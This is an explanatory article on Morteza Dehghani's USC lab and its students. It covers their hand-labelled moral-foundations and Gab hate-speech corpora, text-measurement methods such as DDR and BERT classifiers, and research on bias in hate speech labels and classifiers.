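# Morteza Dehghani's Computational Social Science Laboratory, its students and its influence

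## The laboratory, its members and the ideas they started from

Morteza Dehghani, a psychologist and computer scientist, is a professor at the University of Southern California (USC), where he leads a research group that studies moral values and prejudice through the language people use. The group was called the Computational Social Science Laboratory for years and is now the Morality and Language Lab. Its work includes two corpora (collections of texts) made up of social media posts labelled by hand. The Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus is labelled for moral language, and the Gab Hate Corpus for hate speech. Mohammad Atari, Joe Hoover, Brendan Kennedy, Aida Mostafazadeh Davani and Justin Garten, all former members, did much of the laboratory's work between 2015 and 2022.

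### Origins, aims and money

Dehghani earned a doctorate in computer science at Northwestern University in 2009 and stayed there as a postdoctoral researcher in psychology in 2010 and 2011, according to *Morteza Dehghani*, his USC Dornsife profile. His thesis combined the two subjects in a cognitive model of moral decision-making. By then, he and his colleagues had built MoralDM, a computer model of moral choice. They had also begun to study Iran's nuclear programme as a "sacred value", the term psychologists use for something people refuse to trade for material gain. By 2011 he was comparing how conservative and liberal blogs discussed the plan for a mosque near the World Trade Center site. He came to USC that year, became an assistant professor in 2014 and a full professor in 2023.

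The laboratory is part of USC's Brain and Creativity Institute, and its methods partly reflect this. According to USC Dornsife, the group analyses stories, speeches, news articles and social media, and also uses behavioural experiments and brain scans. Its stated focus is natural language processing (NLP, the branch of computing that deals with human language) guided by psychological theory, which it uses to examine human values "without relying on preset questionnaires".

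Questionnaires cover only the values that their designers thought to ask about, and they reach only people willing to fill them in, who seldom include the members of an extremist forum. Posts on such a forum are written without a researcher's prompting, but people write them for an audience, and those who post are not a random sample of any population. The laboratory used questionnaires as well as text. Hoover wrote software to map the survey answers that visitors leave at the website YourMorals.org, and Hoover, Atari and colleagues (2021) used YourMorals respondents in the first study of *Investigating the role of group-based morality in extreme behavioral expressions of prejudice*. Like the questions in a survey, the categories that the group looked for in text were set in advance, since they came from an existing theory.

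Two grants from the US National Science Foundation correspond to the laboratory's two main lines of work. From 2015 to 2018 Dehghani held a $640,000 grant with the psychologist Jesse Graham, who had helped develop moral foundations theory, and the sociologist Stephen Vaisey, to study how moral messages spread and how they affect behaviour. The foundation then gave Dehghani alone $711,000 through CAREER, its programme for early-career faculty, to develop computational methods for predicting hate crimes. USC Dornsife dates this award (number BCS-1846531) to 2018 and 2019. It evidently supported work for longer, because USC Today's *Hate speech on social media is fueled by users’ shared moral concerns* (2021) credits it with funding a study published in December 2021.

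Defence agencies also funded much of the work. Dehghani shared $1.9 million from DARPA, the US military's research agency, for work on sacred values and the framing of stories, and $1.4 million from the Army Research Lab. Hoover says the Army Research Lab funded the laboratory's research on online moral outrage and violent protest.

The lab changed its name between December 2021 and 2025, but the exact date is not documented. Dawson (2020), writing for USC's engineering school, used the old name in September 2020, and USC Today still used it in December 2021. By 2025 a doctoral student, Ziabari, was linking to the Morality and Language Lab's website from a CV. A third name, the Cognition, Alignment and Language in Machines (CALM) Lab, appeared in 2026 and seems to be another renaming, although in October 2026 USC Dornsife still placed a current psychology student, Yalda Daryani, in the Morality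 and Language Lab.

The lab's newest name fits the work of some current students. Sourati, a doctoral student in computer science, studies how language models reason by analogy and how they affect society. Ziabari lists recent papers with Dehghani on multilingual models and on the loss of linguistic diversity as people write with AI. Daryani's research on how moral beliefs can lead to violence and discrimination is closer to the lab's older agenda.

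### Students from two departments

Hoover and colleagues' paper lists Hoover and Atari under psychology, Davani and Kennedy under computer science, and all four under the Brain and Creativity Institute. The group's publication list shows a loose division of labour along these lines. Davani and Kennedy were first authors of papers at the main computational linguistics conferences in 2019 and 2020, while Hoover and Atari led papers in psychology journals. Kennedy also led a 2021 article in the journal *Cognition*.

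Davani, who worked on the computing side, told the student newspaper, the Daily Trojan, that social phenomena were not her area of expertise. She did not want to build her own casual observations into a model when colleagues could offer theory. In the same profile, *USC student Aida Davani tackles hate speech through AI*, Dehghani credited her with bringing decades of theory about bias and prejudice into computer models.

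By then he had mentored Davani for four years, which suggests she arrived in about 2016. By her own account, she began an internship with Google's Ethical AI team in May 2021, defended her thesis in April 2022 and joined Google Research's Responsible AI team that August. She was still working with Dehghani after the move, and Google Research's *Aida Davani* page lists a 2025 paper they wrote together on gender bias in children's television scripts.

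Atari stayed in academia. When USC Today covered his work in December 2021, he had just defended his doctorate and was already at Harvard, where he joined Joseph Henrich and Jonathan Schulz's Historical Psychology Project. Harvard now lists him as an assistant professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and head of the Culture and Morality Lab.

Hoover left academic research after one more year. At Northwestern's Kellogg School of Management, he ran a team of five people who labelled dehumanising language. He then built language software at Ntrepid, Mantium and S&P Global.

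Much less is documented about Kennedy and Garten. Kennedy's papers with the laboratory run from 2018 to at least 2023, when *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, by Davani, Atari and colleagues, appeared. A Brendan Kennedy of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory spoke on auditing language models in August 2025, according to the American Statistical Association's conference programme entry *Brendan Kennedy* (2025). He may well be the same person, but the entry has no biography to confirm this. Garten's joint papers begin with *Combining Distributed Vector Representations for Words* (Garten, Sagae and colleagues, 2015) and end in 2019.

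In the table, a dash means the information is undocumented. "Joint papers" means the years are those of publications with Dehghani, because better dates were not available.

| Member | Department | Years in the laboratory | Thesis | First post | Latest confirmed post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammad Atari | Psychology | 2019–2023 (joint papers; he left in 2021) | — | Postdoctoral fellow, Harvard (2021) | Assistant professor, University of Massachusetts Amherst (September 2026) |
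| Aida Mostafazadeh Davani | Computer science | About 2016–2022 | *Integrating Annotator Biases into Modeling Subjective Language Classification Tasks* (2022) | Research scientist, Google Research (August 2022) | Google Research (July 2026) |
| Justin Garten | — | 2015–2019 (joint papers) | — | — | — |
| Joe Hoover | Psychology | 2015–2019 | — | Postdoctoral fellow, Kellogg School of Management (2019) | Associate director of machine learning, S&P Global (2023) |
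| Brendan Kennedy | Computer science | 2018–2023 (joint papers) | — | — | — |

### Moral foundations theory

Moral foundations theory holds that moral judgement rests on several distinct concerns. USC Today lists the five common ones, each with its opposite: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, purity and degradation. The theory also holds that moral judgements start as gut reactions with evolutionary roots, and that reasoning plays a smaller part. Someone who condemns flag burning, even when nobody gets hurt, is judging by loyalty. Psychologists often call loyalty, authority and purity the "binding" concerns because they hold a group together, whereas care and fairness protect individuals.

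The laboratory used the theory to connect morality with hatred. Dehghani told USC Today that morality gives a society its structure, but that "extreme forms of it can lead to the opposite". Atari said that people who believe others are doing something morally wrong may feel obliged to act, even if that means posting hate speech or committing a hate crime.

The causation may run the other way. People may come to dislike a group for other reasons, such as fear or competition for work, and use moral language afterwards to justify themselves. Researchers cannot easily tell these explanations apart from a corpus of posts, because the same words would appear in either case. Controlled experiments can do more, since researchers decide what participants hear about other people's morals and then measure the effect. The laboratory often ran both kinds of study for the same paper.

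### From a post to a score

To find moral or hateful language in millions of posts, the laboratory needed software, which in turn required labeled examples. People called annotators produce these by reading texts one at a time and giving each a label. An annotator might read a post that accuses a senator of selling out the country and label it as loyalty, or more exactly as betrayal. Several annotators usually label the same post, and they often disagree. The usual remedy is a majority vote, which gives the post the label that most of them chose and discards the rest. A post that two annotators call hateful and a third calls harmless therefore enters the data as hateful.

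A computer also needs the words as numbers. A word vector is a list of numbers that stands for a word, learned so that words used in similar ways get similar lists. O'Connor (2025) gives an example in a university lecture, *Word Embeddings (more)*. A reader who doesn't know the term "ong choi", but reads that people sauté it with garlic and serve it over rice, and has read the same about spinach, will guess that it is a leafy green.

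The training method in the lecture, word2vec, makes that guess by arithmetic. It gives each word *w* one vector and each neighbouring word *c* another, and estimates the probability that the two really occur together:

P(+ | w, c) = σ(w · c), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The dot product w · c multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results; the function σ turns that sum into a value between 0 and 1. As the program works through a corpus, it adjusts the vectors to raise the probability for pairs that occur together, such as "jumps" and "fox", and to lower it for pairs drawn at random. As a result, words that appear in similar contexts move towards similar vectors.

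Researchers then compare two words by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, u · v / (|u| |v|). The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose "spinach" has the vector (0.9, 0.1), "ong choi" (0.8, 0.2) and "truck" (0.1, 0.9). The cosine of spinach with ong choi is 0.99, and with truck it is 0.22. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

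Vectors of this kind are limited because a word has the same vector in every sentence, so "pure" is represented identically in "pure water" and "pure of heart". BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, computes a new vector for each word from the words around it. The laboratory built its hate speech classifiers of 2020 and 2021 on BERT.

A classifier is a model that assigns a text to a category. The simplest kind multiplies each number that describes the text by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through the sigmoid function, σ. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the annotators' labels as closely as possible. For a new post that wishes death on a religious minority, the classifier might return 0.93, and with a cut-off of 0.5 the post counts as hate speech. BERT does far more computation first, but its last step is much the same.

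To judge a classifier, researchers run it on labelled posts that they kept out of the training. Simple accuracy is a poor guide, because hate speech is rare. If 100 posts in 1,000 are hateful, a program that never flags anything is right 90% of the time and useless. Researchers therefore report two other quantities. Precision is the share of flagged posts that deserved it, and it falls with every false positive, a harmless post that the classifier marks as hateful. Recall is the share of deserving posts that the classifier flagged. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

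F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a classifier flags 80 of the 1,000 posts and is right about 60 of them, its precision is 60/80, or 0.75. Its recall is 0.60, because it found 60 of the 100 posts it should have flagged. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.67. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures, so a classifier cannot get a good score by flagging every post.

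The F1 score, however, measures only how well the classifier agrees with the majority of the annotators, so it does not penalize a model for learning a prejudice they share. It also does not distinguish between 20 false positives scattered at random and 20 that all fall on posts by or about gay people.

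## Measuring moral values in text, 2014 to 2021

### From word lists to seed words

For years, researchers scored a text for moral content by counting words. The standard list was the Moral Foundations Dictionary of 2009, which has 324 words and word stems according to *Acquiring Background Knowledge to Improve Moral Value Prediction* (2017). A program adds one to a text's loyalty count each time it finds a word from the loyalty list. Anyone can check such a score by eye, but it misses every relevant word that isn't on the list. Longer lists still had gaps. The second edition has more than 2,000 words, but in *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) noticed that it includes "deify" and not "deified". They also found a 140-word post that scored for authority because it contained "refuse" once.

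Garten, Hoover and colleagues proposed a way round the missing words in *Dictionaries and distributions* (2018). Their method, distributed dictionary representation (DDR), starts from a few seed words for each concern. For loyalty these might be "loyal", "solidarity" and "patriot". A program averages the word vectors of the seeds into one vector, c, averages the vectors of all the words in the text into another, d, and takes the cosine between the two:

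c = (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n

d = (w₁ + … + wₘ) / m

score = cos(c, d)

Suppose a concern has two seed words, with the vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). Their average is (0.9, 0.3). If the words of a post average to (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.78. Dividing by the lengths of the two vectors, about 0.95 and 1, gives the post a score of 0.82. A post can score without containing a seed word, so one that calls someone "comrade" can score for loyalty even though "comrade" is not a seed word.

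Averaging word vectors discards word order, so "the police attacked the protesters" and "the protesters attacked the police" get identical scores. It also handles negation badly, because "not" adds only one more vector to the average and leaves "he did not betray us" close to "he did betray us". In a long text, the neutral words outweigh the few moral ones. The method also still requires someone to choose the seed words.

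Kaur and Sasahara (2016) took a similar approach in *Quantifying moral foundations from various topics on Twitter conversations*, applying latent semantic analysis, an older way of deriving word vectors, to tweets about subjects such as abortion and immigration. Care was the dominant concern in those conversations, and purity was the most distinctive. *From text to measurement* offers DDR as dictvectoR, a package for the statistical language R that can measure any concept, moral or not, for which a user can supply a word list.

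The laboratory used DDR early on in Hoover, Johnson and colleagues' *Moral framing and charitable donation*. The team scored tweets about Hurricane Sandy to see which moral concerns accompanied talk of giving, then tested the resulting hypotheses in preregistered experiments, some of which involved real donations. Generating hypotheses is a sensible use of a rough measure, because wrong scores would lead only to a failed experiment.

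### The Twitter corpus

To find out how rough these measures were, the group needed tweets that people had judged. Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues (2020) released 35,108 of them in *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus*, on seven topics: All Lives Matter, Black Lives Matter, the 2015 Baltimore protests, the 2016 presidential election, Hurricane Sandy, #MeToo, and tweets that other researchers had gathered to study hate speech.

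Moral language is rare even on such topics, so the team selected tweets by DDR score rather than at random. For each topic and each label they took the 500 tweets with the highest scores, then added 500 with scores near zero. The corpus therefore cannot be used to estimate how often Twitter users moralise. Even after this selection, the annotators found no moral content in 4,452 of the 4,961 hate speech tweets.

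The label scheme has ten moral categories, a virtue and a vice for each of the five concerns, plus "nonmoral". The team separated virtues from vices because a tweet can condemn cruelty without expressing tenderness. A tweet can carry several labels.

Thirteen USC undergraduates labelled the tweets after repeated training sessions, with at least three assigned to each tweet. Ten placed themselves to the left of centre. Their supervisors asked for consistency but told them not to abandon their own judgement just to agree with the others. The final labels come from a lenient majority vote in which half the annotators are enough, so a tweet that two out of four called "purity" counts as purity. This matters most for the election tweets, which usually had four annotators each. Among the moral labels in that set decided by an even number of annotators, about 61% rested on a tie.

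Fleiss's kappa measures agreement among annotators, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. It ranged from 0.16 for All Lives Matter to 0.38 for Black Lives Matter. For purity, it was no higher than 0.28 on any topic. The team also reported a kappa adjusted for rare labels, which makes agreement on purity look excellent, at 0.76 to 0.98.

Adjusted agreement can be high even when kappa is low. For example, if two annotators each mark five of 100 tweets as purity and only two of those tweets are the same, they agree about 94 tweets, and the adjusted figure is 2 × 0.94 − 1 = 0.88. But chance alone would produce agreement on 90.5%, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.37. Of the 94 agreements, 92 are on tweets that neither annotator marked as purity. Plain kappa is therefore the better guide to whether two people recognise purity in the same tweets, although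 Hoover and colleagues call the adjusted agreement reasonably high.

The team then tested four ways of predicting the majority label. The first three fed word counts or DDR scores to a simple classifier. The fourth used an LSTM, a neural network that processes a text word by word and so keeps some information about word order. The table gives F1 scores over the whole corpus.

| Method | Any moral content | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
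|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts, first dictionary | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Word counts, second dictionary | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| DDR | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| LSTM | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

DDR was better than word counting at distinguishing moral tweets from the rest. It was worse than either dictionary at distinguishing one moral concern from another, except for fairness. The seed words for loyalty and authority are probably close together in the vector space, and an average is too coarse to separate them.

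These scores are now out of date. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022) reports scores of 0.82 for fairness and 0.54 for purity, using BERT on a subset of the same tweets.

### Protest, purity and prejudice

Mooijman, Hoover and colleagues had already used the Baltimore labels in a study of violence, *Moralization in social networks and the emergence of violence during protests* (2018). They argued that people are more inclined toward violence when they see a protest as a moral issue, and even more so when they think others share their view. They used a neural network to identify the moral tweets among 18 million posted during the protests over Freddie Gray's death in police custody, and used the number of arrests per hour as a proxy for violence.

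Arrests tended to be higher in the hours after people posted more moral tweets. USC Dornsife's *Social media posts may signal whether a protest will become violent* reports that moral tweets nearly doubled on days when protesters and police clashed. This part of the work is correlational. Arrests also depend on how many officers are on the street and what orders they have, and a single event, such as a march or a speech, could cause both the tweets and the clashes.

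The experiments test the psychology more directly. In each, more than 200 people read a paragraph about the 2017 clashes in Charlottesville, Virginia, and rated statements about using violence against far-right protesters. The preprint, *When protests turn violent*, reports that people were more likely to endorse violent protest over an issue when they moralised it, but that the effect depended on how far they believed others shared their values. The experiments support the proposed mechanism, though they measured agreement with statements about violence rather than participation in it.

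In *Purity Homophily in Social Networks* (2016), Dehghani and colleagues analysed more than 700,000 tweets and found that differences in purity language, but not in other moral language, predicted how far apart two users were in the network. In laboratory experiments, they then varied how morally similar another person seemed and found that differences over purity made people keep their distance.

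The 2021 paper on prejudice by Hoover and colleagues also combined observation with experiments, in five studies. In the first, the team used the YourMorals questionnaires to estimate the moral values of residents in US counties and compared these estimates with the presence of hate groups. Counties whose residents put more weight on the binding concerns of loyalty, authority and purity tended to have more hate groups. The team used spatial models because neighbouring counties resemble each other, and an ordinary regression would treat them as independent evidence.

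A pattern among counties does not show that the people with these values are the ones who join hate groups. The groups might recruit the few residents who feel out of place there. The later studies therefore turned to individuals. Participants who held binding values more strongly were more likely to think extreme acts of prejudice justified, and a belief that the targeted group had done something morally wrong accounted for part of the link. The experiments can test whether that belief has an effect, but they too measure whether people call such acts justified, not whether they commit them.

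### Whether words reveal values

Annotators judge the moral values a tweet expresses, which may not be the ones its writer holds. A politician may praise sacrifice because the audience likes to hear it, and someone who is deeply troubled by cruelty may post about football instead. Hoover and colleagues acknowledge in the coding guide for the Twitter corpus that moral signals can be insincere.

For *Moral concerns are differentially observable in language* (2021), Kennedy and colleagues gathered 107,798 Facebook status updates from 2,691 English-speaking users who had also filled in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. They tried a range of text analysis methods to see how well each person's language tracked their answers. Moral concerns were detectable in language, but to very different degrees, with purity the easiest to detect and fairness consistently the hardest.

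This nearly reverses the order of the classifiers' scores on single tweets, where fairness comes first and purity last. Detecting a value in a tweet is a different task from learning about the person who wrote it. Almost everyone complains of unfairness when the news gives them cause, so talk of fairness is easy to spot but does little to distinguish one speaker from another. Purity language is harder to identify in a single post, but people who use it often may differ from those who don't, perhaps because they are religious.

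The objection therefore matters more for some uses of the measures than for others. Tweets about fairness from a city are weak evidence of its residents' values. The protest study is less affected because its first part concerns how much moral rhetoric was circulating, regardless of what the writers privately believed.

### New platforms

The Twitter corpus became a standard resource partly because of its size. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) lists other hand-labelled sets of only 750, 2,050 and 2,648 tweets. Researchers elsewhere have copied its design. Cao, Hu and colleagues had at least three trained annotators label each of the 25,671 comments in *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (2024), which come from the Chinese platform Weibo, with ten moral categories, as in the Twitter corpus.

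The laboratory's own successor was the Reddit corpus of Trager and colleagues, with 16,123 comments from 12 forums on US politics, French politics and everyday life. They wanted material from outside Twitter, where short posts and the platform's conventions shape how people moralise. Reddit comments can run to thousands of characters, users are more anonymous, and each forum has its own community and norms. A revised version of the theory had also split fairness into equality (equal outcomes) and proportionality (reward according to merit), so the corpus labels them separately. It also has a label for "thin morality", which covers moral judgements that fit none of the named concerns.

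The team trained 27 undergraduates for two months and kept the five best for most of the work. They again used DDR to find enough moral comments, but only 323 comments received a majority vote for purity.

With two corpora, the team could train BERT on one and test it on the other. On the Twitter corpus, a model trained on Reddit scored 0.53 for care, compared with 0.75 for a model trained on tweets. For purity, the scores were 0.28 and 0.54. Fairness had the largest gap, 0.35 compared with 0.82, partly because the categories had changed. Trager and colleagues call the transfer encouraging, but the lower scores are more a reason for caution about running such a model on unfamiliar text. The Twitter team had already advised researchers to label some of their own data first.

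Nguyen and colleagues, at the Australian National University, tried to solve the problem by training Mformer, a relative of BERT, on varied texts. They used 87,135 in total, from both of the laboratory's corpora and a set of sentences from news articles. They measured the model by AUC, the probability that a text with a given label scores higher than a text without it, for which guessing would give 0.5. On held-out texts from the same sources, Mformer scored between 0.83 and 0.85, depending on the moral concern.

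Mformer's results varied across four datasets it was not trained on. It scored 0.95 for authority on short scenarios written by psychologists and 0.81 to 0.86 on debate arguments, but only 0.65 to 0.75 on moral rules drawn from chatbot replies. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that careless labels in that last dataset explain part of the drop. They cite "It's wrong to fight in an unjust war", which the dataset does not label as being about fairness.

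DDR, the seed-word method, did worst in their tests, scoring 0.51 to 0.59, behind plain word counts. They used their own seeds and took the raw cosine as the score, whereas Hoover and colleagues had passed DDR scores through a trained classifier. The laboratory had also used DDR to pick its tweets, which may have hurt the method's results because the corpus is full of texts that lie near the seeds but that annotators rejected. But DDR also came last on the news sentences, which nobody had used it to select.

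Better measurement changed some findings. Nguyen and colleagues used Mformer to reanalyze an earlier study of a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The earlier study had used the second dictionary and found every concern except fairness to be prominent in posts about family and marriage. With Mformer, the team found only loyalty to be prominent. The two methods gave different results for most of the study's 47 topics, and the team concluded that many published results might need to be re-examined.

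### Large language models as annotators

A large language model can label a post from written instructions alone, without training on either corpus. In 2025, Skórski and Landowska published two papers, a month apart, that reached opposite conclusions about how well this works. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, published in July, found that prompted models did worse than a smaller model trained for the task. Claude Sonnet 4 missed 68% of the loyalty tweets in the Twitter corpus. *Beyond Human Judgment*, published in August, reported that such models typically rank among the best 25% of human annotators, and that Claude Sonnet 4 missed only 20% of loyalty tweets.

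Much of the reversal probably comes from the answer key. In July a label counted as correct if even one annotator had chosen it. In August the researchers estimated how often each annotator errs and used that to calculate how probable each label is:

P(label k) ∝ π_k × θ₁ × θ₂ × … × θ_J

Here π_k is how common label k is, and each θ is the probability that a particular annotator would answer as they did if k were the true label. Suppose 20% of tweets express loyalty, and each of three annotators flags half of those and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If one annotator flags a tweet, the weights are 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025 for loyalty and 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.065 against, so the probability of loyalty is 28%. If two flag it, the probability is 78%. Leaving the first tweet unlabelled is therefore an error under July's rule but probably correct under August's.

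The August study found that human annotators missed 52.7% of moral content on average, while the models missed 19.4%. The models raised more false alarms, 16.1% compared with 10.1% for the humans. The study's design somewhat favors the models, because it counted each one as an extra annotator, which influenced the answers the model was judged against. The Reddit comparison also included only six human annotators.

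Training on labelled examples still helps when the new texts resemble those examples. In *Less Is Moral*, Fu and Rizoiu (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on hand-labelled texts that included 30% of each corpus's training data. It reached an AUC of 0.87 on the Twitter corpus and 0.91 on the Reddit corpus, compared with 0.77 and 0.80 for MoVa, a prompting-based system. On the psychologists' scenarios, which were new to both, MoVa scored higher, with 0.96 to the trained model's 0.89. The prompted models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may since have narrowed.

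Researchers have also used the corpora to study language models. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) derives a vector for each moral concern from a model's internal activity and checks the vectors against Reddit comments. It uses only comments with a single, confident label, which makes the check clean but leaves out comments that human readers disagree about.

Fu and Rizoiu found that users in Twitter discussions of COVID-19 tended to endorse others with a similar moral profile on all five concerns, most strongly on loyalty, with a correlation of 0.46. In 2016, Dehghani and colleagues had found such an effect only for purity. The two studies differ in topic, type of network and classifier, so the newer result does not refute the older one, but it does make purity's special role in online friendships seem less certain.

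## Hate speech classifiers and the biases they learn, 2018 to 2023

### The Gab Hate Corpus

While part of the group labelled tweets for moral content, Kennedy led work on a second corpus, for hate speech, which Dehghani's CAREER award funded. Its posts come from Gab, a social network popular with the American far right, where the suspect in the 2018 Pittsburgh synagogue shooting had posted. Kennedy, Atari and colleagues (2022), in *Introducing the Gab Hate Corpus*, describe 27,665 posts, each with labels from at least three annotators. (Some of the laboratory's other papers print 27,655.)

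Researchers often collect hate speech by searching for slurs and other keywords, which finds only the kinds of hatred they searched for. The laboratory instead drew a random sample of Gab posts, so hateful posts are a minority in the corpus. They made up 2,027 of the 24,353 posts, or about 8%, in the portion that the group later used to train classifiers.

The annotators looked for "hate-based rhetoric", a term the laboratory defined in a 2018 coding manual. US law offered little help with the definition because it protects much speech that other democracies punish. According to *The (moral) language of hate*, which builds on the corpus, the group relied on definitions from Canada, the Netherlands and Germany. It also drew on research into prejudice and dehumanisation. The two main labels are "human degradation", for attacks on a group's dignity, and "calls for violence". Annotators also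 recorded what kind of group a post targeted.

Eighteen trained research assistants made 91,967 annotations and often disagreed. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2021) reports a Fleiss's kappa of 0.23, or 0.67 when adjusted for rare labels. As with purity in the Twitter corpus, the adjusted figure is higher mainly because annotators get credit for agreeing on the many posts that none of them marked.

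The laboratory released every annotator's labels for the Gab corpus, which was unusual. *Annotation Datasets* (2022), a blog post by someone looking for such data, lists the corpus among the few examples. The individual labels later made the corpus useful for models that predict each annotator's label.

### Over-sensitivity to group identifiers

Words such as "Muslim" and "Jews" occur so often in Gab's hateful posts that a classifier trained on posts like these can learn to rely on those words, whatever the rest of the sentence means. Dixon and colleagues had measured this problem in 2018, in classifiers that marked harmless sentences as toxic for containing words like "gay". In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020), Kennedy, Jin and colleagues found it in BERT, which flagged a New York Times sentence about ethnic hatred among black Africans.

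The simplest remedy is to delete the group identifiers from every post, but this also removes information the classifier needs. "Muslims are a disease" becomes "are a disease", and the classifier can't distinguish an attack on a religion from a remark about malaria and measles. As Kennedy and colleagues deleted more identifiers from the input of a simple word-count classifier, it produced fewer false positives but became worse at finding hate speech.

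Their own method keeps the words and limits how much each one can sway the model by itself. It uses a technique called sampling and occlusion, which Jin had developed with Xiang Ren, a USC computer scientist and co-author of the paper, and others. Take the sentence "my Muslim neighbour called". A program subtracts the model's score for "not hate" from its score for "hate", then blanks out "Muslim" and does the same again. The drop between the two results is the word's contribution to that sentence. Next, a language model suggests different neighbouring words, as in "the Muslim student called", and the program repeats the comparison for each new version. The word's importance, φ(w), is the average drop:

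φ(w) = average of [s(x) − s(x without w)]

Here s is the hate score minus the non-hate score, and x is the sentence with its sampled neighbours. If three versions give drops of 1.5, 2 and 2.5, the importance of "Muslim" is their average, 2. Changing the neighbours separates the effect of the word from the effect of the phrase around it.

Kennedy and colleagues added a penalty to the loss, the measure of error that training reduces:

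total loss = classification loss + α × Σ φ(w)²

The sum covers every group identifier in the post, and α sets the strength of the penalty. An identifier with an importance of 2 adds 0.1 × 2² = 0.4 to the loss when α is 0.1, and 4 when α is 1. Training therefore pushes the importance of these words towards zero. The model can still learn that "Muslim" beside "vermin" signals hatred, because the penalty applies to the average effect of "Muslim" across many sets of neighbouring words.

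To test the method, the team took 25 identifiers, including "muslim", "gay", "women" and "whites", from the words that a simple classifier weighted most heavily. They then gathered 12,500 New York Times articles containing these words and assumed that none was hateful, so every flagged article counted as a false positive.

Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021) repeated the experiments in *Reproducibility Report*, mostly using the original code. The table shows both sets of results as percentages. "News accuracy" is the share of articles the classifier did not flag, and a dash means the 2021 team reported no result.

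| Method | F1 on Gab, 2020 | News accuracy, 2020 | F1 on Gab, 2021 | News accuracy, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 67.91 | 77.79 | 60.14 | 70.48 |
| Identifiers deleted | 63.44 | 89.78 | 57.84 | 84.35 |
| Penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.52 | 83.16 | 64.24 | 74.56 |
| Penalty, α = 1 | 66.67 | 90.06 | — | — |

In the 2020 results, plain BERT flagged 22% of the harmless news articles. Deleting the identifiers cut this to 10%, but recall on Gab fell from 67% to 60%, so the classifier missed more hate speech. The penalty at α = 1 did equally well on the news articles and kept recall at 69%, but precision fell from 70% to 64%, so the model raised more false alarms about Gab posts. This may be because it came to rely on hostile words that also occur in harmless posts. In the ranking of words by importance, "muslim" fell 1,855 places after training with the penalty, while "infection" rose 2,556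 and "poisoned" rose 357.

The milder penalty, α = 0.1, gave the best F1 score but removed fewer than half as many false positives from the news articles as α = 1 did. A platform would have to choose between the two based on which errors it most wants to avoid. The milder penalty may not improve detection at all, because plain BERT's F1 score had a standard deviation of 3.1 points over ten runs, about twice the gain. The 12-point rise in news accuracy at α = 1 is much larger than variation of that size.

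Purohit and colleagues got lower scores on Gab than the original team but saw a similar pattern, with F1 and news accuracy each rising about four points at α = 0.1. On a second dataset, from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, the original team had raised news accuracy from 92.29 to 95.40 with α = 1. In the repetition it fell from 91.87 to 90.86, although Purohit and colleagues wrote that they had reproduced the improvement. A drop that small is within the variation between runs, so the penalty probably made no difference. There was also less room for improvement, since plain BERT trained on Stormfront already classified about nine in ten news articles correctly.

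The news test is limited because newspaper prose is unlike the posts that a moderation system has to classify. A classifier might pass an article about gay rights and still flag a gay teenager's post. The penalty doesn't help with words that aren't on the list, or with hatred that depends on background knowledge. Kennedy and colleagues give the example of a Gab post that calls Donald Trump's insult to Haiti, El Salvador and Africa the simple truth.

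### Stereotypes among annotators

The penalty changes how a classifier learns from its labels but relies on those labels being correct. Davani, Atari, Kennedy and Dehghani studied whether prejudice affects the labels too. They reported three studies in the 2021 preprint and again, with more classifiers, in the journal version, *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes* (Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2023).

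They worked from the stereotype content model, a social psychology theory that Susan Fiske and colleagues published in 2002. It holds that people judge groups on warmth (whether a group has good intentions) and competence (whether it can act on them). Americans tend to see elderly people as warm but not competent, and rich people as competent but not warm.

For the first study, the team recruited 1,228 US adults and kept the 857 who passed checks on their understanding of hate speech. About half were Democrats and half Republicans. They rated a typical member of each of eight groups, including Muslims, immigrants, women and communists, on scales from 1 to 8. Warmth was the average of three ratings, but competence was measured only by a rating of intelligence. The participants then labelled 56 Gab posts, seven about each group. The researchers had chosen posts on which the corpus's original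 annotators disagreed, where a reader's attitudes have the most room to affect the label.

People labelled more posts about a group as hateful when they saw that group as more competent, but perceived warmth did not predict their labels. The effect was small. Each extra point of perceived competence went with 3% more hate labels, and going from 1 to 8, the full range of the scale, went with 23% more. Davani and colleagues suggest that untrained annotators are more willing to protect groups they regard as competent and tend to ignore attacks on other groups.

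Participants also disagreed more with one another about posts on groups they considered less competent. The preprint and the journal version both state that a one-point fall in perceived competence goes with a "25.2% increase" in the odds of disagreement. The coefficient they report is −0.29, which gives

e^(−0.29) = 0.748 and e^(0.29) = 1.336

A one-point rise in competence therefore lowers the odds by 25%, and a one-point fall raises them by 34%. Both versions use the 25% figure for a fall.

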